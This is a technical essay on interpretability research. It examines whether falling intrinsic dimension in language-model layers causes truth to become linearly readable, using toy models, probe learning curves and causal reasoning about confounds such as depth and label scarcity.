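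In other collections of models, pooling the data could exaggerate the negative correlation between dimension and probe accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that larger models tend to end at a lower dimension. Truth probes also tend to work better on larger models, possibly for unrelated reasons. In the study by Cho and colleagues, every model below a billion parameters is a base model and every larger one is instruction-tuned, so the effects of size and instruction tuning are hard to separate.

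### Analyses that allow for depth

One of several partial remedies is to correlate changes between layers instead of levels, to test whether the AUC rises most over the layers where dimension falls most. In the GPT-2 table, these changes correlate at +0.09, +0.95 and −0.83. The signs match those from subtracting a line, but four differences per model are no more reliable than five remainders. The method is more useful with measurements at every layer, but it magnifies noise because the true change from one layer to the next is small and each difference contains the errors of two measurements.

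A permutation test that shuffles blocks of adjacent layers can replace the usual p-value. Shuffling blocks keeps the similarity between neighbouring layers, while shuffling individual layers would destroy it and make almost any real profile look significant. For a 32-layer model, the analyst could remove the trend across layers, cut the dimension profile into eight blocks of four layers, then repeatedly shuffle the blocks and recompute the correlation with the AUC. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The trend has to be removed first because shuffling would break it, and that alone would make the original correlation look exceptional. The blocks also need to be long enough that layers a block apart hardly resemble each other, which is hard in a network with only a few dozen layers.

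Treating each model as one observation is usually safest. This means calculating one depth-adjusted correlation per model, then checking whether the signs agree. With 11 models, even a split of nine to two would not be very convincing, since chance alone produces a split at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so there may be fewer than 11 independent observations. If five families all had the same sign, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.06. This standard is much harder to meet than p < 0.001 from a pool of layers, and a study would need more families to meet it comfortably.

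None of this helps much when depth nearly determines dimension. In the GPT-2 table, a linear fit on depth accounts for 97%, 99% and 95% of the variance in dimension. An analysis that adjusts for depth can use only the remaining 1 to 5%, much of which may be estimation error. More layers and more statements would reduce that error, but they wouldn't weaken the relationship between depth and dimension.

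It is also unclear whether an analyst should adjust for depth at all. If later layers make truth readable by compressing, adjusting for depth removes part of the effect. If they make truth readable in some other way and also happen to compress, an analyst who doesn't adjust will wrongly attribute the effect to compression. The correlations are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to use a causal diagram to decide. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) faces a similar difficulty in relating the dimension of layers to how well they predict brain recordings. It describes such analyses as "rife with co-dependencies that are difficult to disentangle", even though it also includes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on brain data.

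The most informative layers are those where readability stops rising with depth. Readability often peaks well before the output. In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, Cho and colleagues found the best probe between 46% and 75% of depth. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether five open models would answer, or had answered, correctly. The probes' probabilities were usually most accurate around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. If dimension keeps falling in layers where the AUC falls, the two correlate positively there, contrary to the causal claim. If dimension rises in those layers, as in Mistral, the claim has passed a test it could have failed, although the last layers also prepare the next-word prediction, which could lower the AUC by itself.

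### Layers where dimension and readability rise together

The negative correlation depends on dimension mostly falling across the layers, but many studies report that dimension peaks in the middle layers. Cheng and colleagues found that abstract information about the text first becomes available at this peak. They trained small non-linear probes on surface, syntactic and semantic properties of sentences, and linear classifiers on the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments. Layers before the peak did poorly at the syntactic and semantic tasks and transferred poorly to sentiment and toxicity, while layers from about the peak onwards did fairly well. Readability therefore improves as dimension grows over the first part of the network.

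They also looked at what the high-dimensional layers retain, using a measure called information imbalance. For each of N text sequences, it takes the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) · Σ (rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A).

Δ is near 0 if texts that are close in layer A are also close in layer B, and near 1 if closeness in A doesn't predict closeness in B. Δ from the peak to the first layer was high, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had not been neighbours at the input. But the peak layers of different models predicted one another well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model has replaced the surface form of the text with something more abstract, and that this takes more dimensions. Untrained models had no such peak. Among the five trained models, those that reached it earlier were better at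 predicting text, though five is a small sample for such a claim.

Other studies have also found the peak. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports it in the middle layers of every model tested, using a different estimator and longer passages, and reports a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a peak at 40–60% of depth in six models, with dimension reaching about 20 to 22 before it fell to between 11 and 15.

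The smallest GPT-2, whose dimension falls at every step in the table above, is also one of Mabrok's six models. The difference may come from the text, since Mabrok used tokens from encyclopedia articles, while Cho and colleagues used the last tokens of question-and-answer pairs. If dimension instead rises over the first half of GPT-2, while the AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.70, the correlation over those layers is positive. Model families also differ in where compression is strongest. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemma models compress high-level topics most in their early and final layers, and that only the Llama family does so in the middle.

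Other kinds of readability also appear at or just after a peak in dimension. In the multiple-choice experiments of Joshi and colleagues, most models committed to an answer at the peak or slightly after it. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) predicted activity in people's visual cortex from the hidden states of two models reading image captions. The predictions were best immediately after the last high-dimensional phase.

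These studies don't measure truth, which could behave differently from syntax or sentiment. But there is a hint that it may behave similarly. The truth probe in Llama-3.1-8B worked best at layer 16 of 32, which is within the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found from about layer 7 to layer 20 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. This comparison is weak evidence because it uses two models and two kinds of text, but it would be easy to repeat on one model with one set of statements.

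A peak before good readability fits more than one explanation. A network might have to expand its representation to compute a statement's meaning, then compress it to make its truth readable. The later compression might instead be a by-product of preparing the output. Under either explanation, the AUC should be high just after the peak.

### The same layer with different inputs

Varying the input while holding the layer fixed removes depth from the comparison. Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, did this by adding 0 to 20 worked examples to the prompts of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B. Dimension, averaged over all layers, tended to rise until there were roughly 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. Up to that peak, higher dimension went with higher accuracy, and in five of six combinations of model and dataset, the number of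 examples with the highest dimension also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

Janapati and Ji's comparison with fine-tuned models shows the opposite pattern. Fine-tuned models had lower dimension and higher accuracy than models prompted with examples. Janapati and Ji note that Doimo and colleagues had found higher dimension after fine-tuning, so this result may depend on the setup. Both comparisons measure the accuracy of the model's answers, which can improve without changing how well a linear probe reads truth.

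Dimension can also vary from one answer to the next. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, had two Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They estimated the local dimension at one layer around the last token of each answer, using its 500 nearest neighbours. Correct answers tended to have lower local dimension than incorrect ones, about 8.7 against 12.0 on the trivia dataset. Scoring answers by local dimension alone gave an average AUC of about 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.76 for the larger, compared with 0.69 and 0.74 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty.

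Yin and colleagues also repeated the measurement at every layer. Average dimension rose towards the middle of the network and then fell, and the AUC of their detector followed the same curve one or two layers later. Their rule for choosing a layer is therefore to take the one after the layer with the highest total dimension. Within a layer, correct answers tended to have lower dimension, but layers with higher average dimension tended to give better detection. These results are compatible because the first compares answers and the second compares layers. A negative correlation among answers is therefore not evidence of a negative correlation among layers.

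The finding within layers is itself in doubt. When Cho and colleagues re-ran Yin and colleagues' method, they got an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58, even though they picked the more favourable sign for each model. But their re-run differed from the original in ways that could matter. It used 20 neighbours, while Yin and colleagues found that the method kept improving with more and needed around 200 to match the best uncertainty-based methods. It also scored supplied answers, whereas the original scored answers the models generated.

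That last difference could explain most of the gap. Yin and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer has a higher local dimension because it combines a human-written question with text the model made up, which mixes two distributions. They tested this by giving a model the first half of a correct answer and letting it write the rest. The mixed answers usually had a higher local dimension than either the full correct answer or the model's own, even when the model's own answer was wrong. If this explanation is right, local dimension reflects mixing more than falsehood. Supplied answers contain no text from the model, so local dimension should do little to separate true ones from false ones, and the re-run found roughly that.

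A fixed-layer comparison would test the causal claim more directly if it used whole sets of statements. An experimenter could take one layer and, say, 30 topics with equal numbers of true and false statements, train a separate probe on each topic, and correlate the probes' AUCs with the topics' within-class participation ratios. Depth cannot produce a correlation here because it doesn't vary. Familiarity still could, since a model may represent well-known topics differently and also know more of the answers. Restricting every topic to facts the model demonstrably knows would reduce that problem. The experimenter could then repeat the comparison at several layers to see whether the correlation keeps the same sign.

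## Rival explanations and what each predicts

A correlation between dimension and AUC would fit at least five explanations, even if it persisted after every adjustment for depth. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that changing the variable on its left would change the variable on its right.

- Compression: later layers → lower dimension → truth easier to read.
- Growing signal: later layers → stronger truth signal → lower measured dimension. The stronger signal also raises the AUC.
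- Shared depth: more computation → lower dimension, and by a separate path, more computation → truth easier to read.
- Few labels: lower dimension → less noise for a probe to fit → higher AUC when labels are scarce. The best possible probe stays the same.
- Coincidence: one feature of the architecture → truth easier to read, and an unrelated feature → lower dimension.

Several of these explanations can hold in the same model. For example, dimension might fall because the network is preparing its output, and a probe trained on few labels might still benefit from the drop.

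### What theory says about compression

The compression explanation has some theoretical support from work on manifold capacity. A manifold here is the cloud of hidden states that a network produces for one object or category in all its variations. If P clouds in N dimensions are each assigned at random to one of two groups, capacity is the largest P/N at which a flat boundary can usually separate the groups. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) shows that capacity is higher when the clouds have a smaller radius and dimension. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) adds that capacity is also higher when the centres of the clouds are less correlated.

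When the theory is applied to truth, each cloud represents one factual claim in many wordings. A layer that shrinks these clouds should make it easier for a linear probe to separate true claims from false ones. But published measurements mostly cover a whole set of different statements, and compressing the whole set can make separation harder. If capacity stays the same while the clouds together go from spanning 40 dimensions to spanning 10, a flat boundary can separate only a quarter as many clouds. Under the theory, then, compressing the wordings of each claim should help a probe, but compressing the differences between claims should hurt it. This may not hold for truth, because the theory averages over random groupings of the clouds, and training may have arranged them to suit the particular grouping into true and false.

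Paraphrase data could distinguish the two kinds of compression. To check that their probes' results didn't depend on wording, Cho and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each answer and found that paraphrases of the same answer cluster together. Repeating this measurement at every layer would show whether each claim's cluster shrinks with depth, although five points are too few to estimate a cluster's dimension.

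*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines a different compression hypothesis, that models prefer correct answers because they allow a shorter description of the training data. This hypothesis does not concern the dimension of hidden states, and neither of Krestnikov's two experiments on the mechanism ended up supporting it.

### How far a growing truth signal can lower the dimension

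A growing truth signal can lower a pooled participation ratio by itself, as the earlier example with four directions showed, and the size of the effect depends on the signal's strength. Cho and colleagues found that measuring the distance to two class averages worked about as well as classifiers that also model the shape of each class. The signal is therefore mostly a mean shift, which makes a toy version easy to build.

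Take 20 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1 within each class, and equal numbers of true and false statements. Along one direction, move the average of the true statements up by s and that of the false ones down by s. This adds s² to the pooled variance in that direction, so

PR = (20 + s²)² / (19 + (1 + s²)²).

The score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one has mean 2s and standard deviation √2. The best probe's AUC is therefore Φ(√2 · s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

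| s² | AUC | Pooled participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 19.2 |
| 1.77 | 0.97 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 13.1 |
| 5.95 | 0.9997 | 10 |

In the toy model, signals as strong as those Cho and colleagues found (AUC 0.80 to 0.97) lower the participation ratio by 1% to 11%, and only an almost perfect signal halves it. They reported a much larger fall in dimension, and they measured intrinsic dimension, which a mean shift should affect even less. Once the classes are well separated, nearly all of a state's neighbours come from its own class, and the shift doesn't change the shape of either class. One truth signal of realistic strength therefore explains little of a halving, at least in this toy model.

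The toy model's most doubtful assumption is that all directions start with equal variance. Suppose the truth direction has variance 4 within each class and the other 19 have variance 1. The participation ratio then starts at 15.1. A signal with an AUC of 0.92 now needs s² = 4, and it lowers the ratio to 8.8, a fall of 42%. If the truth direction instead starts with variance 0.25, a signal with the same AUC raises the ratio slightly, from 19.4 to 19.8. So the growing-signal explanation is still viable if truth lies along a direction that already had a lot of variance. Cho and colleagues found some evidence against that condition: in all 11 models, directions chosen with labels gave better probes than directions chosen without them. Measuring the within-class variance along the truth direction would test the condition directly.

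The toy model also assumes that truth lies along a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single axis and finds that the gap between them widens with the share of facts that the model can't produce. If the statements came from four topics in equal numbers, each with its own truth direction and s² = 4, the pooled ratio would be 18 instead of 13.1. Other signals growing alongside truth would lower the ratio, since a model may also come to separate statements by topic, sentence form and its own confidence. Five such signals, including truth, with s² = 4 each would bring the ratio down to 11.4, but truth would account for only a small part of the fall.

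The participation ratio within each class stays at 20 in every row of the table, so observing a fall within classes would be evidence against this explanation. It would not quite refute it, because if the model shifts familiar facts a long way and unfamiliar ones hardly at all, the growing signal also stretches each class along the truth direction, which can lower the ratio within classes.

### Computation that produces both changes

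Cho and colleagues describe three phases across the layers. Early layers extract features of tokens, middle layers integrate meaning, and late layers make correctness linearly readable. On the shared-depth explanation, this same processing also lowers the dimension of the representations. As it stands, almost any observation across layers would fit this explanation. It becomes testable only if it specifies which computation causes both changes, so that an experimenter can block that computation and see whether both disappear.

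One rival explanation is that attention moves information between tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small three-layer models and found that in four of five random initialisations, the truth signal formed at one token and attention then copied it to a later one. A probe at the later token would improve sharply across the layers where the copying happens. The dimension at that token could change over the same layers, because attention also brings in other context, but lowering the dimension by other means would not copy the signal there.

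*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that, after the truth signal peaks, attention strengthens it while the MLP weakens it. A layer's AUC therefore depends on the balance between the two, which can shift whether or not the dimension changes.

### A truth direction that forms without compression

Ravfogel and colleagues fully worked out one mechanism that does not involve falling dimension. Their training data consist of four-token sequences, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the sequences and random in the rest.

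This gives a model a reason to track truth. If y was correct, y′ will be correct too, but if y was random, y′ could be anything. With many possible attributes, a model that uses this clue saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ)

bits when it predicts y′. That is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Real text has some of this structure. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article both carried the label "certainly false" about twice as often as they would by chance.

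The simplest model has one attention layer, which applies a learned matrix W to the tokens so far, averages the results and adds them to the current token's vector. Each word has an input direction e and an output direction u, and a vector that points along u raises the probability of predicting that word. After training, W has roughly this form:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

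All four coefficients are positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The subject contributes its correct attribute minus itself, and the attribute contributes its subject minus itself. When "Paris" follows "the capital of France", the two France terms partly or wholly cancel, as do the two Paris terms. When "Rome" follows, four terms remain: minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy and minus Rome. The squared length of the sum is smaller for the true sequence by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

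A linear probe can't use this difference in length yet, as the first half of the paper's Theorem 2 proves. The true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same subjects and attributes as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Each hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the two true states add up to the same vector as the two false ones. Any linear probe therefore gives the two true states the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true states above a threshold and both false ones below it.

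The model then normalises each state by dividing it by its length. Suppose the state at y contains the token's own vector and a vector that marks its position, and that in a false sequence it also contains the four extra terms. Suppose also that all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The state's squared length is then 2 for a true sequence and 6 for a false one. After division, the position vector has a coefficient of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in true sequences and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 in false ones. A linear probe that reads only this coefficient separates true from false sequences perfectly. The second half of Theorem 2 shows that a linear separator exists whenever 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ is not zero.

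Normalisation multiplies every true state by one number and every false state by another, so each class's participation ratio and intrinsic dimension stay the same. Only the pooled dimension can change, because the classes change size relative to each other and their averages move apart. Dividing by a smaller length helps the model by making its prediction of y′ more confident after a true statement.

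Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with all its parameters free, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. Linear probes for truth abruptly began to work at around 7,500 batches, or about a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model learned to put less probability on the memorised attribute when the first statement was false. Probes worked on states from after the normalisation but did no better than guessing on states from before it, as the theory predicts. A higher share of true sequences delayed the truth signal, which still appeared at 99.9% but not at 100%.

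Small transformers trained on natural-language facts also memorised first and encoded truth later. The evidence from a large model, Pythia-6.9B, is more mixed. Its memorisation and probe AUC rose together for much of training. At step 10,000 the model completed 55% of the facts and the AUC was 0.67, and by the end these figures were 88% and 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the linear separation in this model, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They call their mechanism one route to a truth direction and probably not the only one.

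The toy model therefore shows that compression isn't necessary for a truth direction to form, but it doesn't explain how one forms in Pythia. There is also a hint against compression in Pythia itself. Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of its last-token states rose at every layer during training, so truth became easier to read while dimension was growing. This is only a hint because the two results come from different texts and training changes much else in a model.

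### Linear readability as a result of architecture

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture forces some information into linear form. Two parts of a transformer read the residual stream through a fixed matrix: the part of attention that copies information between tokens, and the final step that scores each possible next token. For either part to pick up the same feature in many contexts, the residual stream has to represent that feature the same way each time.

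Their theorem applies when a linear interface reads a feature as w · h. Two contexts that need the same reading can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so everything relevant to the feature lies in a subspace shared by all contexts. They argue that one dimension is enough for a feature with two values, such as true and false.

The theorem assumes much of what it seems to explain, because it covers only "communicable" features, which by definition a linear readout can recover. It shows what follows if a model reads truth linearly, but not why a model must do so. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, for example, truth affects the next prediction through the length of the hidden state, and the linear direction is a by-product of normalisation.

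An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the weaker claim that linear readouts encourage linear features. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of its linear output step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, compared with roughly 1% expected from guessing. With some random seeds, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe worked, so a non-linear readout allows non-linear features but does not require them.

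This argument supplies half of the coincidence explanation, a reason for truth to be linear that doesn't involve dimension. The other half is a separate reason for dimension to fall. It might fall as preparation for next-word prediction, or because a few very large directions account for most of the variance. If the two causes happen to act over the same layers in most transformers, the correlation would be real and repeatable, but we couldn't use it to predict the effect of changing the dimension.

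### "Set the dimension" is not one intervention

Dimension is a property of a set of hidden states, so an experimenter can change it only by changing many states at once, and there are many ways to do that.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the same problem with cholesterol. In their invented example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one kind is high and the other low. The chance of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial of one drug would still give a clear result, but the result wouldn't show that another drug might do the opposite.

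The toy with 20 directions has the same problem. Start with s² = 1, so that the pooled participation ratio is 19.2 and the AUC is 0.92, and bring the ratio down to about 10 in five different ways:

| What the experimenter does | Pooled ratio | AUC of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Removes nine directions unrelated to truth | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| Removes the truth direction and nine others | 10.0 | 0.50 |
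| Raises the variance of one unrelated direction to 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| Adds noise along the truth direction | 10.0 | 0.72 |
| Moves the class averages further apart | 10.0 | 0.9997 |

Someone who reports only one row can support almost any conclusion about compression. A measure that combines the clouds' size and dimension has the same weakness, because changes in one can offset changes in the other. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021), the capacity of small, high-dimensional clouds depends mainly on radius times the square root of dimension. Cutting the dimension from 40 to 10 while doubling the radius would leave that product unchanged.

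Even when labels are scarce, compression could either help or hurt a probe. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses a classifier built from class averages and finds that its error rises with the variance in irrelevant directions, so removing those directions should help. In the theory that *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies, a higher participation ratio lowers the error, other things being equal. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the amount of noise and the second concerns how widely it is spread. If the same total noise is spread over more directions, errors in the estimated class averages overlap less with the noise in a new item. Removing noise directions should therefore help a probe with few labels, while squeezing the same noise into fewer directions should hurt it, even though both lower the participation ratio.

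Spirtes and Scheines also give a case where the problem disappears. If the chance of heart disease were 0.3 no matter how total cholesterol reached the medium level, the effect of setting it to medium would be well defined. An experimenter can check whether the same holds for dimension by lowering it in several ways, none chosen using the truth labels, and seeing whether the AUC responds similarly. If it doesn't, the experimenter should report a range of effects or limit the claim to one method, such as "removing random directions until the ratio is 10". Writing do(D = 10 by method R) instead of do(D = 10) makes the method explicit.

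### Predictions for the three kinds of test

The predictions below concern three tests. In the first, the experimenter reduces the states of every layer to the same number of dimensions, trains new probes, and checks whether probes on later layers still do better. In the second, the experimenter lowers the dimension at one layer of a trained model without using truth labels, then runs the later layers and trains new probes on their states. The third compares models that predict text equally well but were pushed towards different ranks in training. Unless noted in the table, the probes are trained with plenty of labels.

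The first test mainly checks the few-labels explanation. It can't by itself separate compression from shared depth, because projecting early states onto fewer directions doesn't recreate non-linear compression by the network. If the network compresses non-linearly, later layers could keep some of their lead at equal dimension.

| Explanation | Probes at a fixed dimension | Edits to a trained model | Rank changes in training |
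|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Later layers lose some or all of their lead | AUC rises in the layers after the edit, and several methods agree | Lower-rank models have a higher AUC |
| Growing signal | Later layers keep their lead | Lowering the dimension doesn't raise the AUC; removing the difference between class averages restores some of the pooled dimension | Lower rank brings no gain; pooled dimension falls as the truth signal forms, while within-class dimension stays about the same |
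| Shared depth | Later layers keep their lead | Lowering the dimension doesn't raise the AUC; blocking the shared computation undoes both changes | Lower rank brings no gain; both changes appear as the model learns the shared computation |
| Few labels | The lead disappears, and without the reduction it shrinks as labels are added | AUC rises with few labels but not with many | Lower-rank models need fewer labels, but their best probe is no better |
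| Coincidence | Later layers keep their lead | An edit can undo either change and leave the other in place | AUC doesn't follow rank; a non-linear output step can make truth harder to read linearly without raising the dimension |

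## Probes with the number of dimensions held fixed

In a fixed-dimension test, an experimenter reduces the hidden states of every layer to the same number of coordinates k, say 10, and trains the same kind of probe on the same number of labels at each layer. If later layers are easier to read only because a probe has fewer dimensions to deal with there, the AUC should hardly change with depth.

The test takes little compute because it needs only stored hidden states. Its results are easy to misread because the choice of coordinates and the number of labels can each create or hide a rise in AUC.

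### What a linear projection can improve

Reducing the dimension of a layer's stored states with a linear projection P cannot improve the best linear probe. Since w · (Ph) = (Pᵀw) · h, any probe w on the projected states gives the same output as the probe Pᵀw on the original states.

Projected probes still often score higher on held-out data. When they do, training on the original states did not produce the best weights, usually because there were too few labels for so many dimensions. The same applies to transfer between datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA and tested it on science questions, the AUC was 0.50 with all 3,584 dimensions and 0.64 with five. The full space contained a probe at least as good as the five-dimensional one, but training on TruthfulQA did not produce it.

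### How much a shortage of labels can distort the comparison

If two round Gaussian classes have means 2 standard deviations apart, the best probe has an AUC of Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, regardless of the number of dimensions. Suppose an experimenter has 100 labels, half of them true, and uses the difference between the two sample means as the probe. Its error has variance 0.04 in each dimension. Over 10 dimensions the squared error adds up to 0.4, which is small compared with the squared distance of 4 between the actual means. Over 1,000 dimensions it adds up to 40, so the probe's direction is mostly noise.

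For a distance Δ, d dimensions and n labels, the expected AUC is roughly

AUC ≈ Φ( Δ² / √(2(Δ² + 4d/n)) ).

| Labels | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

If a network's states went from 1,000 of these dimensions to 100, the measured AUC would rise by 0.17 with 100 labels but by only 0.01 with 10,000, even though the best possible probe is equally good in both layers. An experimenter who tests only one label count can't distinguish this from a real improvement, so they need a learning curve at every layer.

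The formula suggests a convenient way to plot the curve. Write the AUC as Φ(z). Then

1/z² = 2/Δ² + (8d/Δ⁴) · (1/n),

which is a straight line in 1/n. Its height at 1/n = 0 gives the AUC that the probe would reach with unlimited labels, and its slope gives the cost of the extra dimensions. If compression only saves labels, the slope should fall with depth while the height stays put. If later layers really do separate the classes better, the height should fall too.

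Cho and colleagues published learning curves for two models, but not for every layer. With 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, their class-average probe on Qwen2-7B had AUCs of 0.780, 0.827, 0.869, 0.893 and 0.907. These points lie close to the line 1/z² = 0.50 + 29.5/n, which reaches an AUC of about 0.92 with unlimited labels. This extrapolation is not theirs, but it is consistent with the 0.913 that the same kind of probe scored with their full training set. With 10 labels the probe scored 0.638, well below the line's prediction, so the approximation fails when labels are very scarce. Extrapolating from their smaller set of figures for GPT-2 gives about 0.81. The same curves for early layers would show how much of those layers' low AUC comes from a shortage of labels.

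### Choosing the k dimensions

Random projection discards more of the truth signal when the cloud has more dimensions, even though the matrix P is random and uses neither the labels nor the data. If each class is round and fills D dimensions, a random projection to k dimensions keeps on average a fraction k/D of the squared distance Δ². With Δ = 2, clouds of 10, 40 and 100 dimensions all have a best AUC of 0.92 before projection. After projection to k = 10 dimensions, the best AUC is still 0.92 for the 10-dimensional cloud, but it falls to about 0.76 for the 40-dimensional one and about 0.67 for the 100-dimensional one. Random projection therefore gives compressed layers an advantage, even with unlimited labels, so a rise in AUC with depth under this method is weak evidence that truth has become easier to read in the full state.

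PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the k directions with the most variance. It favours layers where truth lies along a high-variance direction, so a growing truth signal can raise the AUC at fixed k just by moving into the top k. PCA can also miss the signal when there is too little data. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a cloud of points with variance λ in one direction and 1 in the others. In p dimensions, the top principal component of a sample carries no information about the λ direction unless the sample has more than p/(λ − 1)² items. Two equal-sized classes with means 2 standard deviations apart give a pooled variance of 2 along the truth direction, so λ = 2. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, PCA would then need more than 4,096 statements to pick up that direction. With twice as many, the squared cosine between the top component and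 the truth direction would still be only about a third. Real activations have much less even variances, so these numbers are only a guide, but many truth datasets are smaller than this. PCA doesn't need labels, so the experimenter can fit it on a large separate collection of statements.

PLS uses the labels to choose its directions, so it has to choose them using only the training data in each fold. Otherwise, the test labels leak into the directions and can greatly inflate the score. Suppose the labels of 1,000 statements are coin flips and the hidden states are isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions. If the experimenter fits the first PLS direction on all 1,000 statements and scores the same statements with it, the expected AUC is Φ(√(2 · 4,096/1,000)), or about 0.998.

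Even with proper folds, PLS at fixed k doesn't equalise the difficulty of estimation across layers, and it can't rule out the few-labels explanation. For two classes, the first PLS direction is the difference between the class averages, so a one-dimensional PLS probe is the same as the difference-of-means probe in the full space. Cho and colleagues report both for nine models, and the AUCs agree to three decimals in all nine. The probe's input is one number, but finding that number requires an estimate in thousands of dimensions. The learning curve for Qwen2-7B shows the same problem with eight PLS coordinates. Its slope is 29.5, which the formula gives for about 60 equally noisy dimensions, whereas eight dimensions chosen in advance would have given a slope of about 4.

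None of the three methods is neutral. PCA fitted on separate statements is probably the best default. Running random projection as well would show how much the results depend on the choice of method, and running PLS would indicate how well a label-guided reduction can do.

### The PLS sweep in 11 models

The nearest thing to a published fixed-dimension test is the sweep by Cho and colleagues, who varied the number of PLS dimensions at the best layer of each of their 11 models. Five of the models show the range of results on TruthfulQA:

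| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 32 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

The estimate that the truth signal has 2 to 8 dimensions comes from the range in which probe performance peaked across all 11 models. In every model, performance fell when more dimensions were added. Cho and colleagues infer from this decline that the extra dimensions must carry mostly noise, because if truth were spread over many directions, adding dimensions would at worst make no difference.

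This is right about noise, but the decline is weaker evidence about truth than the paper suggests. Each PLS direction after the first fits whatever the earlier ones left unexplained in the training labels, and in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, some direction will always fit the remainder by chance. The variation between folds grows accordingly, from 0.003 with one dimension to 0.034 with 32 in GPT-2. A larger input is not harmful in itself. On all 768 dimensions of GPT-2, the plain difference of means scored 0.72 and a regularised linear probe 0.75, both far above the 0.62 scored with 32 dimensions. The peak therefore depends on how PLS selects directions as well as on how many directions the truth signal occupies.

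The position of the peak also varies with the setup. In the main sweep, Qwen2-7B peaked at 5 dimensions. In a second sweep with a fixed layer and slightly different settings, the same model peaked at 12 on TruthfulQA, though the difference between its scores at 12 and 8 was within the noise. It peaked at 3 on science questions, 5 on fact-checking claims and 2 on common-sense questions.

A sweep over both layers and dimensions is more relevant to the causal claim. Cho and colleagues ran one on a single model, which they don't name, though the layer and the score match Mistral-7B. With five PLS dimensions at every layer, the AUC ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. At layer 23, it ranged from 0.86 with one dimension to 0.92 with five. They conclude that the choice of layer matters 11 times as much as the number of dimensions, based on relative gains of 77% and 7%. The absolute gains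 are 0.40 and 0.06, a ratio of about 7. With the number of dimensions fixed, the probe still does much better at some layers than at others.

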